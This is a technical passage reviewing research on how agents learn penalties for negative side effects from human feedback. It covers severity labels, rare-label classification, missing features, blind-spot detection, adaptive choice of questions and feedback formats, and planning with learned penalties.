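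These maps show which states are covered, but a forest that ignores coordinates needs coverage of feature combinations. Large blank areas on a map may therefore be harmless. The driving agent could learn everything it needs from one street with a puddle and a pedestrian, if the car drove down it at both speeds. But a careful demonstrator might cross the entire city without ever driving through a puddle at high speed, so a well-covered map can still lack the one combination that matters.

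Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of such biases on predictions in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. Some of the fruit is bad, but the agent cannot tell which. A random forest had to predict from the positions of the paddle and the fruit where the agent's usual action would be a serious mistake. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P) with the share of real dangers that it catches (recall, R):

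F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When the simulated supervisor accepted only the best action, a forest trained on random states scored 0.99 out of 1 on unlabeled states. Forests trained on corrections or demonstrations scored between 0.45 and 0.48. These forests scored only slightly better on labeled states, so extending the labels was not the main difficulty.

With a lenient supervisor, corrections did better than demonstrations on unlabelled states, scoring 0.52 against 0.27 or less. This is because a lenient supervisor intervenes only when the paddle gets close to bad fruit, which is where the agent needs labels, while a good demonstrator keeps the paddle far away from it.

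An agent can also ask about dangerous states without visiting them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the user judges hypothetical behavior generated by a model. The resulting reward model identified all the unsafe states in a test set, although the agent had visited none of them during training. Agents that had to visit a state before asking about it rarely reached unsafe states and often crashed once deployed. Approval feedback has the same advantage when the person judges a simulated move, as in the robot-arm study.

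### Rare severe labels

Even with random questions, severe side effects may be too rare to learn from. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, Anand and Saisubramanian counted about 300,000 harmless states and 4,000 severe ones. A hundred questions about random states would include no severe ones about 27 percent of the time, and four hundred would include about five on average.

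With so few examples, a forest can seem accurate without detecting any harm. When Anand and Saisubramanian trained one on the implicit format that uses eye movements, its accuracy was 98.68 percent, but its F1 score for severe side effects was zero. Harmless states also make up 98.68 percent of the game, so the forest apparently labeled every state harmless. Forests trained on approval, annotated approval and demonstrations in box-pushing seem to have done the same. All three had an accuracy of 61.57 percent and F1 scores of 0.76 for harmless moves and zero for mild and severe ones, which are the scores of a classifier that never predicts harm.

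The result for annotated approval is surprising, because its labels are exact and the domain has few combinations of features. Annotated corrections reached 0.89 for both mild and severe in the same domain. Perhaps the random questions rarely involved a harmful move. Another possible reason is that the features describe the robot's current cell, while the damage depends on where it goes next. The papers list only state features as inputs and don't explain how the prediction accounts for the action.

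Selecting settings by mean squared error can make the problem worse. Suppose one Freeway classifier labels every state harmless, while another labels every severe state correctly but also labels 2 percent of the harmless ones severe. With harmless coded as 0 and severe as 2, the first has a mean squared error of about 0.053 and the second about 0.079. The search would therefore choose the first, even though it misses every severe state.

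In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, including Kamar, one of the originators of severity labels, had addressed the problem that dangerous examples are rare. They repeated the dangerous examples in the training data until both classes were the same size, and they chose settings by F1. Because this makes a forest raise too many alarms, they held back 30 percent of the data to adjust the alarm threshold until the predicted share of dangerous states matched the share in the training data. None of these steps appears in the descriptions of the severity-label forests.

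Poor predictions don't always lead to bad behavior, since false alarms do little harm when the agent can take another route. Anand and Saisubramanian also tested their adaptive method, in which the agent chooses the feedback format as it learns. In Freeway, its forest had an F1 score of only 0.03 for severe side effects and an accuracy of 72 percent. Given the number of states, these figures imply that it caught roughly a third of the severe states and wrongly labeled about 80,000 others as severe. Yet the agent caused only 6 severe side effects on average, compared with 752 for an agent that learned nothing and 3.6 for one that knew every side effect in advance.

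In box-pushing, the adaptive method's forest scored zero at identifying severe side effects, but the agent still caused no damage. Pushing an unwrapped box does mild damage on wood and severe damage on carpet, and wrapping it once, at a cost of 1, prevents both. An agent that recognizes only the mild damage therefore still has enough reason to wrap the box.

When damage is unavoidable, the agent can't rely on such luck. In the vase domain, an agent that learned nothing broke an average of 6.8 vases with mild consequences and 4.8 with severe ones. A rival method, which chooses formats by how reliably the person seems to answer, reduced the mild cases to 0.8 but left 5.1 severe ones. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute this to a reward function that didn't fully capture the two penalties. Their method left 0.7 mild cases and 1.3 severe ones.

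In medicine, too, missing a serious illness and overestimating a minor one have different consequences. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) trains its models with a matrix that sets a separate penalty for each combination of true and predicted severity. For side effects, such a matrix could penalize labeling a severe collision harmless far more heavily than the reverse. Rare severity levels need separate treatment. *Enhancing Depression Detection via Question-wise Modality Fusion* (2025) describes existing ordinal methods as unsuitable for unbalanced data and modifies one to predict the severity of depression when some levels are much rarer than others.

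### Learning costs from sparser labels

Recent methods for safe reinforcement learning, which train agents to keep penalties for unsafe behavior within a limit, are designed to need even less information from people. Most train agents offline, from recorded behavior.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), each recording stops at the first unsafe step and has a single label for whether a violation occurred. The method infers a cost for each earlier step, in simulated highway driving and in a reaching task with a robot arm. *OSIL* (2026) starts from recordings that people would rather not see repeated, and estimates how likely each state-action pair is to belong to such a recording. Both methods produce graded numbers, but these don't measure severity. A small scratch that occurs in every bad recording could get a higher cost in *OSIL* than a broken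 bowl that appears in only one.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) handles the shortage of violations cautiously, by requiring a cost function to mark between 10 and 30 percent of the samples as unsafe. In one pushing task, a candidate function marked a sample as unsafe if the robot was within 0.3 meters of a hazard or nearly touching a pillar. That covered only 2 percent of the samples, so the function had to be revised. The 10 percent minimum guards against a model that labels everything harmless, but it guarantees false alarms if fewer than 10 percent of the samples involve real damage.

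Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask which of two short clips is safer, and whether each of 200 full recordings exceeded a cost limit. They learn a safety score for each state from the comparisons, average it over each recording, and train an agent to imitate the safest recordings. The agents stayed within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, and selecting recordings by their true costs gave the same number. A simpler classifier trained only on the 200 yes-or-no answers gave 11, and training it on numerical costs instead didn't help.

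This is some evidence against collecting grades of harm, but it has limited bearing on severity labels. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the answers, so they contained no human error. The agents also only had to stay below a limit, which is a yes-or-no matter, whereas an agent choosing between denting a cardboard box and breaking a glass bowl needs to know which is worse.

Haroon and Fleming also found that exact costs can be less useful than learned ones. In a simulated running task with a cost limit of 20, the agent reached a total of 235 when they used exact costs to give more weight to safer individual steps, but stayed within the limit when they used learned scores. They explain that the learned scores also fall in the states leading up to a violation, which warns the agent earlier. An agent that plans with severity labels needs this warning less, because its model already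 lets it look ahead to the damaged rug. For such an agent, a penalty that spreads to neighbouring states would mostly cause needless detours.

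## When the agent's features hide what makes an effect severe

Suppose the designer of the box-pushing robot leaves the surface type out of its features. The robot then describes each move only by whether it is pushing the box, so it can't distinguish a push over bare floor from a push over a delicate rug. A person who watches both will label the first "none" and the second "severe". Both labels are correct, but the robot receives them as conflicting labels for one kind of move. More labels won't settle the conflict, because the robot's description of each move will still omit the surface.

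In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent with human feedback may not need to observe a side effect if it observes the conditions that trigger it. For example, a robot can protect a rug without perceiving dirt, but it has to perceive the rug. The 2026 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* avoids the problem of hidden features by assuming that every state-action pair has exactly one true severity label. In its robot-arm study, the state included everything about the cargo and obstacle that determines severity.

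### When an average penalty misleads

If half of the identical-looking pushes have a penalty of 0 and half have a penalty of 10, regression predicts 5, the penalty for a mild side effect, even though none of the pushes caused one. A classifier has no majority label to predict, so whether it predicts "none" or "severe" depends on which examples happen to be in each tree's random sample. All of the pushes then get the same penalty, either 0 or 10.

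The average penalty is the right one to use if the hidden condition changes at random and the robot can't check it before acting. Suppose the owner lays a delicate rug in a corridor on half of all days, and dirtying it carries a penalty of 10. A robot that pushes its box through the corridor once a day will incur an average penalty of about 5 per day. A planner that assigns a penalty of 5 to each trip will therefore make good choices in the long run.

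If the rug always lies in the same place, the average is misleading. Suppose a short route takes 10 pushes, 4 of them over the rug, and a long route takes 14 pushes over bare floor.

| Penalty per push | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| True penalties | 40 | 0 |
| Regression: always 5 | 50 | 70 |
| Classifier: always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier: always 10 | 100 | 140 |

The robot takes the short route with all three learned penalties. The penalty learned by regression is even higher for the harmless route, because that route involves more pushes. Adding the robot's coordinates to the features would resolve the conflict, but only as long as the rug stayed in the same place.

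The average also depends on which pushes people label. If only a tenth of everyday pushes cross the rug, the expected penalty is 1, but a supervisor who mostly comments on pushes over the rug could easily produce an average of 5. The robot also can't tell from a prediction of 5 that the labels conflict and that it should ask someone.

### Removing the decisive features

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of missing features. In box-pushing, they removed the surface type and trained the forest only on whether the robot was pushing the box. In the driving simulation, they removed puddles and pedestrians, which left only the car's speed.

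In both domains, the agent became worse at learning about side effects and at reducing the penalties it incurred. The researchers ran the test with human feedback and with exploration in a simulator. Even exact penalties can't solve the problem, because the forest still makes one prediction for all pushes.

The car can prevent every splash by driving slowly everywhere, but this doubles the cost of each move it would otherwise make fast. A slack just large enough for slowing down at puddles won't cover that, so the car would have to choose where to use its limited slow moves without knowing where the puddles are. The box-pushing robot has no similar option, because pushing the box is its task.

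### Finding states where the agent should ask

An agent that lacks a feature can still learn in which states its judgment is unreliable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call these states blind spots. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car can't tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one, but it should pull over in the first case and keep driving in the second. They advise against simply changing the car's policy for that state, because the two situations need different actions.

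A state is a blind spot if the agent's planned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state. One unacceptable case among ten is enough, so the definition uses the worst case where regression uses the average. The method works as follows:

1. A person judges the agent's actions in real situations or demonstrates better ones. The agent stores each answer under the state it perceives, so one state may collect several conflicting answers.
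2. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard method for combining unreliable labels, averages the answers for each state to make a first guess at its true label.
3. From these guesses, the algorithm estimates how common blind spots are, and how often safe states and blind spots receive each answer.
4. It uses the estimates to weight the answers and revise its guesses, then repeats the last two steps until the guesses stop changing.
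5. A random forest trains on the resulting labels, with more weight on the confident ones, and predicts how likely each unlabelled state is to be a blind spot.
6. While the agent works, it asks a person what to do whenever this probability exceeds a threshold.

When people judge the agent's own actions, a single "unacceptable" proves that the state is a blind spot. An "acceptable" proves little, since it may only mean that there was no ambulance that time. Suppose a fifth of all states are blind spots, and that a blind spot gets the answer "unacceptable" 30 percent of the time. After *k* answers, all of them "acceptable", the probability that the state is a blind spot is

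0.2 × 0.7ᵏ / (0.2 × 0.7ᵏ + 0.8).

This is 20 percent before any answers, about 4 percent after five and 0.7 percent after ten.

The algorithm did much better than a majority vote when given answers about random states, because the vote called most states safe when most answers were "acceptable". The algorithm only matched the majority vote when given demonstrations from a lenient supervisor.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether asking for help prevents mistakes. In their version of the game *Flappy Bird*, the bird should fly low near copper pipes but can't tell copper from steel. With a lenient supervisor, a bird that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. A bird that had learned from corrections asked 14 percent of the time and scored −125.

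A bird trained on demonstrations, with a review of every mismatch, asked only 5 percent of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. The review had marked the states at the start of the approach as safe, so the bird flew high without asking. Reviewing mismatches removes false alarms from demonstrations, but here it also removed useful warnings.

This remedy requires people who can see what the agent can't, give repeated judgments on states that look the same to it, and remain available once it is at work. Blind spots also have to correlate with something the agent perceives. A car that can't recognize ambulances may still register a vehicle's size or color. The box-pushing robot without surface types has no such clue, so it would have to treat every push as a blind spot and ask each time. People's answers also don't distinguish mild effects from severe ones, so the agent can learn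 when to ask but not which damage is worse.

### Teaching the missing feature

A person can instead teach the robot the feature it lacks. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a mug over a laptop until someone pushes the arm aside. The robot may have features for its height above the table and the tilt of the mug, but none for its distance from the laptop.

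The robot first checks whether its known features can explain the push. It assumes that people choose a path τ with probability proportional to e^(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's reward according to the known features. The number β measures how well those features explain what people do. If β is close to zero, all paths are about equally likely and the push looks random. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that a feature is missing.

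It then asks for feature traces. For each trace, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. A neural network learns a function φ that converts the robot's raw state into a number between 0 and 1. The number should fall along each trace, so for two states s and s′ the network uses

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

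Training also encourages all traces to start at about the same value and end at about the same value. Every pair of states on a trace provides a comparison, so ten traces of average length (39 states) yield 7,500 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust that weight, and plans a new path.

With data from a real robot arm, this method learned more accurate reward functions than a method that used full demonstrations. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones. However, the participants all had technical backgrounds, and Bobu and colleagues had told them which features to teach. People who stop a robot unprompted may find it harder to say what bothered them. The researchers also expect difficulty with abstract features,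 such as comfort, and with abrupt ones, such as constraints. The edge of a rug is abrupt in this sense, since one step separates harm from no harm.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that have not yet learned a reward. The person teaches the features one by one, then teaches how they combine.

The severity-label papers don't test feature traces, but a taught feature could serve as another input to the random forest. If the agent had kept its raw sensor readings, it could compute the new feature for moves that people had already labelled, and the old conflicts might disappear without any relabelling. But the readings have to contain the relevant information. In the experiments with the arm, the raw state included the positions of objects such as the laptop. A robot that can't sense the floor's surface could not learn to recognize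 rugs in general, however many traces people gave it.

### Moving objects and using words

When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from whatever stands beside the laptop, so the robot can't tell which object the correction was about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) removes this ambiguity by having the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain why it became acceptable. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop but only the laptop mattered. None of the models learned this from movements of the arm, but one learned roughly the right feature when the person moved the laptop.

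In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop when it carried an open cup, but not when it carried a closed one. The 2020 method has no input for an object's attributes, so it learned the same feature for both cups. Two newer models that received the attributes had almost no error for the closed cup. But Ngui and colleagues had specified by hand whether objects were open, fragile or hot, so the robot had to learn that openness mattered but didn't have to learn how to recognize an open cup. They also produced all the traces themselves.

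It may be easier to tell the robot what it is missing. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person might ask the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model checks whether the existing features cover this request. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

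In a simulated navigation task where behavior was scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a rival method that can only add features scored 1.00 when adding a feature was enough, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing one. Broadening is also risky for severity labels. If an owner complains about an heirloom rug and the robot extends the feature to all rugs, the robot may again be unable to tell the heirloom from a cheap doormat.

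Other recent methods require the feature to be on the robot's list already. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may not have paid attention to it, so the robot explains that it is unsure about this distance and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, such explanations led people to give more informative demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also deals with features that people's teaching leaves unclear, and also assumes a list of candidate features.

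### Changing the environment instead

If the robot can't learn to avoid the rug, somebody can cover it with a protective sheet. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping and recommend it over feedback when nobody knows how well the agent can learn or how much its model captures. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about side effects, and the method can work even when a rug covers the whole floor and the robot can't go around it.

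The agent first shows the person some runs of its current plan. If the damage exceeds what the person tolerates, the person looks for the change ω with the greatest benefit,

U(ω) = penalty before ω − penalty after ω − cost of ω,

assuming that the agent keeps its plan. The agent then plans again in the changed environment. If it can no longer complete its task within the slack, or if the damage hasn't decreased, the person undoes the change and tries another.

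In the box-pushing test, the penalty was 5 for each unit of rug the box crossed. A protective sheet cost 0.2 per unit of rug area, and removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit. Suppose the rug covers 20 units and the robot's route crosses three of them. Either change would avoid a penalty of 15. The sheet would cost 4, for a net benefit of 11, while removing the rug would cost 8, for a net benefit of 7.

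This test had 24 possible changes. After at most five runs, the method found one that prevented all the damage without altering the robot's route. In a driving test with potholes, it prevented all the damage after ten runs if it could try every change, but only reduced the damage if it could try just four.

Agents that learned from approval failed to reduce the damage in either test, which Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute partly to missing features. The box-pushing robot also had no slack, so it couldn't have taken a longer route even if it had recognized the rug.

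Shaping requires someone who controls the environment and can predict the agent's behavior from a few runs. For example, a homeowner can cover a rug, but a passenger can't fill potholes on a public road. Changes that help one robot may also hinder another, or the same robot on a different task.

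## Choosing which states to ask about

Even an agent that perceives everything relevant can ask only a limited number of questions. If it picks states at random, most answers may concern bare floor or empty tabletop and merely confirm what it already predicts. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand and colleagues let the agent choose both the states and the feedback format as it learns. They call this adaptive feedback selection. It works as follows:

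1. The agent groups all states by their features.
2. It gives each group a weight that reflects how wrong its earlier predictions were there.
3. It draws states from every group, and more of them from groups with a high weight. These are the critical states.
4. It picks one feedback format and asks about all the critical states in that format.
5. It adds the answers to its labels, retrains the random forest and predicts the labels again.
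6. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out or its predictions match the answers closely enough.

### Grouping the states

The grouping relies on the idea that side effects depend on a state's features, so states with similar features should have side effects of similar severity. Anand and colleagues use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with K centers, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its states, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. They measure how far apart two states are using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the states' combined features that both have. A cell with grass and a cell with grass and a puddle share one feature out of two, so their distance is 0.5.

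The simulations use three clusters. In the navigation domain, concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle each get their own cluster, so there is also one cluster per severity label. In the December 2024 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian compared two clusters with three, using both K-means and a related algorithm called K-centers. Three clusters generally led to lower penalties than two, which they attribute to more varied questions. This is plausible because every cluster gets at least one question per round, so the agent always asks about a rare kind of state that has its own cluster, whereas it could easily miss that kind of state by asking at random.

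This protection depends on how well the clusters separate dangerous states from safe ones. In the Atari game Freeway, where severe states are rare, the clusters came from the coordinates of the ten cars, and clusters formed this way may not make that separation.

### Measuring how wrong a prediction was

To compare its predictions with people's answers, the agent counts how many of the actions in a state have each label. This gives two lists of frequencies, p̂ for the labels from people and q̂ for the labels predicted by the forest. The agent then calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one list of probabilities predicts another:

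D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) log(p̂(l) / q̂(l)).

The sum runs over the three labels l, and a label that people didn't use adds nothing. The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical and large if people often use a label that the forest rarely predicts. Its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

Anand and colleagues give an example with four actions. In one round, a person marks the third action in a state as mildly harmful. The forest has little data and still predicts that all four actions are harmless. In the next round, the agent asks about a similar state using approval feedback. The person rejects the first action, and the agent records it as severe. The labels for this state are now severe, none, none, none, so p̂ is (0.75, 0, 0.25) for none, mild and severe. The old prediction gives q̂ = (1, 0, 0).

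The agent compares the new answer with the forest's old prediction. Once the forest has trained on that answer, it may well reproduce it, so comparing the answer with the new prediction would show how well the forest had learned rather than where it had been wrong.

Anand and colleagues say the divergence in this example shows that the prediction was wrong, but they don't give its value. The value is infinite because the formula divides 0.25 by a predicted frequency of zero. This would happen very often early on, since the agent starts by predicting that everything is harmless. Infinite divergences would also make the cluster weights impossible to calculate, because each weight is one divergence divided by the sum of several.

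A working program therefore has to do something about the zeros, but the article doesn't specify what. The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small number. If the prediction becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is

0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.98) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.01) ≈ −0.20 + 0.80 = 0.60 nats.

Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 would make it about 1.17 nats, so this small number affects which clusters the agent asks about and when it stops.

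### What the divergence overlooks

The table shows the divergence for several kinds of mistake by a robot arm with four possible moves. The calculation replaces each zero in the prediction with 0.01 and subtracts the difference from the most common label.

| Labels from people | Old prediction | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| right severe, others harmless | right severe, others harmless | 0.01 |
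| right severe, others harmless | left severe, others harmless | 0.01 |
| right severe, others harmless | all harmless | 0.60 |
| right mild, others harmless | all harmless | 0.60 |
| right severe, others harmless | right mild, others harmless | 0.81 |
| all harmless | right severe, others harmless | 0.30 |

The divergence doesn't depend on which action has which label. If a glass bowl stands to the right and the forest predicts that moving left, not right, is severe, the arm will avoid the empty tabletop and may hit the bowl. But the predicted label frequencies match the true ones, so the prediction gets the same divergence as a correct one.

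The two 2024 versions of the method didn't have this flaw, because their formula summed over actions instead of severities. However, the formula used severity labels where the divergence needs probabilities, and neither version explains how to convert the labels into probabilities. The 2026 version solves that problem by counting frequencies, which discards the information about actions.

The divergence is also the same for a missed mild side effect as for a missed severe one, so an agent that has overlooked cardboard boxes in one cluster and glass bowls in another will divide its next questions equally between them. Mistaking a severe side effect for a mild one even produces a higher divergence than missing it entirely. Both predictions give "severe" a frequency of only 0.01, but the prediction that everything is harmless gives a higher frequency to "none", the correct label for three of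 the four moves.

The measure is sensible in one respect, because it penalizes a missed side effect more than a false alarm. The penalty is about twice as large with smoothing at 0.01 and about four times as large at 0.001.

An agent could avoid both flaws by comparing penalties action by action. With penalties of 0, 5 and 10, a missed severe side effect would count as 10 and a missed mild one as 5. Predicting the bowl on the wrong side would count as 20, because the agent would be wrong about two moves. This method needs no logarithms or smoothing, but it would count a false alarm as much as a missed side effect unless the designer gave false alarms a lower weight.

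### Dividing the questions among the clusters

The agent averages the divergence over the states it asked about in each cluster in the previous round. Anand and colleagues call this average the information gain of the cluster, IG(k). The cluster's weight and its number of questions are

W(k) = IG(k) / Σ IG(j),  n(k) = max(1, ⌊W(k) · N⌋),

where the sum runs over all clusters j, N is the number of critical states per round, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the first round, all clusters have equal weight. If rounding leaves some questions over, they go to the cluster with the highest weight.

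Suppose the average divergences in the navigation domain are 0.01 for concrete, 0.30 for grass and 0.60 for grass with puddles, and the agent picks 12 states per round. The weights are about 0.01, 0.33 and 0.66. Rounding gives one, three and seven questions, and the remaining question goes to grass with puddles. The agent then picks the states at random within each cluster.

The next weight of a cluster that received only one question depends on a single state. If the forest was right about that state, the cluster gets one question again, even if the forest is wrong about many others there. The agent will probably find the mistake eventually, but it may take several rounds.

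Hidden features cause a more persistent problem, because the agent groups states by the same features that the forest uses. A robot that can't distinguish a delicate rug from bare floor puts both in one cluster. The conflicting labels keep that cluster's weight high, so the robot wastes much of its query budget on it.

### Choosing the feedback format

Once the agent has its critical states, it calculates a score for each feedback format f and asks in the format with the highest one:

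score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the time or effort an answer takes. t is the number of the current round, n(f) is the number of times the agent has received format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V(f) is the average divergence between people's labels and the forest's predictions after retraining, measured the last time the person answered in format f.

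In their 2026 article, Anand and colleagues call V(f) the information gain of the format and say that the agent chooses the most informative one. The term is confusing because V(f) is in the denominator, so the agent prefers formats with low values. Anand and Saisubramanian explain this in their 2024 workshop paper by defining information gain as the inverse of the divergence. V(f) measures the mismatch left after training, so a low value suggests that the forest has learned from the answers. Anand and colleagues also use "information gain" for the mismatch before training, which the cluster weights use. There the agent looks for high values, because they indicate gaps in its knowledge.

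The second part of the score favors formats that the agent has rarely received. Without it, a format that did badly in an early round, when the forest had little data, might never be chosen again.

The workshop paper lists the probabilities and costs for its simulations. The last column divides one by the other.

| Format | Probability of an answer | Cost | Probability / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.60 | 5 | 0.120 |
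| Annotated correction | 0.65 | 6 | 0.108 |
| Correction | 0.70 | 8 | 0.088 |
| Annotated approval | 0.60 | 7 | 0.086 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.056 |

If every format left the same mismatch and the agent had received each equally often, it would ask for demonstrations. Suppose instead that, in round 9, the agent has received demonstrations and annotated approval four times each, and demonstrations have left a mismatch of 0.3 and annotated approval 0.1. Ignoring ε, annotated approval scores about 1.60 and demonstrations about 1.14, so the agent asks for annotated approval. If it had received only one demonstration, demonstrations would score about 1.88 and it would ask for another.

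These costs are debatable. Approval has the highest cost in the table and demonstration the lowest, but participants in the later robot-arm study found demonstrations the most demanding format and approval the least. The agent in that study used each participant's own ratings of cost and willingness to answer, whereas the workshop version assumes the user supplies them.

Anand and Saisubramanian also gave all formats the same cost and probability, to see which the agent would choose based only on information. The agent tried several at first and then mostly chose approval or annotated approval. It used annotated corrections mainly in early rounds. They explain that approval can cover any state-action pair, while corrections cover only what the agent currently plans to do.

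But a small remaining mismatch doesn't prove that the answers were informative. If a person approves ten moves over bare floor that the forest already considered harmless, the mismatch is zero but the agent has learned nothing. The mismatch can also be small if corrections wrongly mark the same harmless move as severe in every state, because the forest can learn that error perfectly. The agent could instead measure how far the mismatch fell during training, since it already calculates the divergence before and after. The ten approvals would then score zero, but the consistent error would still count as informative.

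The formula is also undefined at the start, because V(f) is zero for every format the agent hasn't received and ε prevents division by zero only in the square root. If the program treats the result as infinite, the agent will try each format until it gets an answer, which is reasonable. But a format that later achieves a perfect match would also have an infinite score, and the agent might never choose another.

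### Deciding when to stop

In both 2024 versions, the agent keeps asking until its budget runs out. In the 2026 version, it also stops if the divergence between people's labels and the retrained forest's predictions falls to a threshold δ, which the designer sets for each problem. A lower threshold makes the agent learn more thoroughly but requires more effort from people.

The loop condition in the printed algorithm contradicts this rule. An agent that followed the condition literally would continue while it had budget left *or* every state was within the threshold, so it could keep asking after it had met its target and spent its budget. The text makes clear that the agent should continue only while it has budget left *and* some state still exceeds the threshold.

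It is also unclear which states the agent checks. The text refers to all states, but the 2026 algorithm predicts labels only for the critical states, partly to save computing time. The December 2024 version predicted them for all states. A check of all states is also harder to interpret in the 2026 version because state-action pairs now start with random labels, since the agent doesn't know how the person will judge them. In 2024, every pair was labeled "none" until somebody answered. If the random labels stayed in place for unjudged pairs, even a perfect forest would disagree with most of them. The worked example instead records the three unjudged actions in that state as harmless.

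Even in the example, good generalization can look like an error. After retraining, the forest predicts that the first action is severe and the third is mild. It learned about the third action from the similar state in the previous round. The predicted frequencies are now (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the recorded ones are (0.75, 0, 0.25), a divergence of about 0.30. The forest is probably right about the third action, but its prediction raises the divergence because the agent has recorded that action as harmless in this state.

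A low divergence shows only that the forest agrees with the answers collected so far. It doesn't reflect dangers that no question has covered. It also doesn't account for actions, so the agent could stop asking while it still expects the bowl on the wrong side. If a missed side effect would be serious, a designer might want to check the forest against a held-out set of labelled moves before the robot starts work.

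The algorithm subtracts the cost of the chosen format from the budget once per round, however many critical states the agent asks about and even if the person doesn't answer. With the costs in the table above, a budget of 400 would allow roughly 44 to 80 rounds. This makes the budgets hard to compare with those in the 2022 experiments, which count individual queries.

### Results in simulation

Anand and colleagues tested the method in the navigation, vase and push domains, with a program in place of the human. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8, while wrapping the box always succeeded. The agent added the task cost and the learned penalty with equal weights. The results are averages over 100 trials.

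They compared it with six other agents. The naive agent knows nothing about side effects, and the oracle knows all of them from the start. A third agent always uses the format with the lowest cost, which is demonstrations under the workshop paper's numbers. A fourth always uses the format most likely to get an answer, which is corrections under the same numbers. A fifth chooses formats by how reliably the person seems to answer. The last uses adaptive feedback selection but picks its states at random, so comparing against it isolates the benefit of choosing critical states.

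At budgets from 400 to 2,500, the adaptive agent incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the other learning agents. With the new stopping rule, it stopped asking questions before it reached a budget of 400 and did about as well as when it used the whole budget. However, these domains suit the method unusually well. In navigation, each of the three clusters contains one kind of ground, so the first round of questions covers every kind. A harder test of the stopping rule would be a domain where some kinds of damage were still undiscovered when the predictions began to match the answers.

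Avoiding damage made the task more expensive. The table gives the average task cost at a budget of 400, without penalties.

| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 36.11 | 36.0 | 39.82 |
| Reliability-based choice of format | 40.10 | 37.42 | 42.15 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.68 | 48.32 |
| Oracle | 51.37 | 54.46 | 44.62 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that their method reduces side effects without substantially affecting the task. This fits the push domain, where the adaptive agent's task cost was 21 percent higher than the naive agent's, better than navigation, where it was 79 percent higher. Much of the increase in navigation was needed to avoid damage, since even the oracle's cost was 42 percent higher than the naive agent's. But the adaptive agent's cost was still about 13 units above the oracle's, which is more than the penalty of 10 for one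 severe side effect. The most likely reason is that the adaptive agent mistook some harmless ground for harmful and went around it.

The task cost of the agent that chose formats by reliability was close to the naive agent's, but it caused more damage where side effects were unavoidable. Its task cost was low because it skipped detours it should have taken.

The adaptive agent's results also changed between versions, while those of the other three agents in the table stayed the same. In the December 2024 version, its task cost was 49.18 in navigation, 63.0 in the vase domain and 46.17 in push. In the 2026 article, its task cost in navigation moved from slightly below the oracle's to 26 percent above it, and in the vase domain from 16 percent above the oracle's to slightly below it. The article doesn't discuss these changes. The revised divergence, the random starting labels and chance could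 all have contributed, and the 2024 standard error for navigation was large, at 13.67. No experiment tests the revisions one at a time, so we can't tell whether counting severities instead of actions made the agent's questions better or worse.

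## Replanning with the learned penalty

When the agent stops asking questions, it has a task cost and a learned penalty for every state-action pair. It then has to decide how much extra task cost to accept for a lower penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues use lexicographic planning, which puts the task first, while *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* uses a weighted sum. The two methods can send a robot down different routes even with the same labels.

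### Task first, side effects second

Strict lexicographic planning uses the penalties only to break ties. If two routes are equally quick, the robot takes the less harmful one, but it won't take an extra step to spare a rug. Slack lets it accept a somewhat slower route to do less harm. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) gives an example where the best value for the task is 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent looks for the least harmful plan with a value between 10 and 15.

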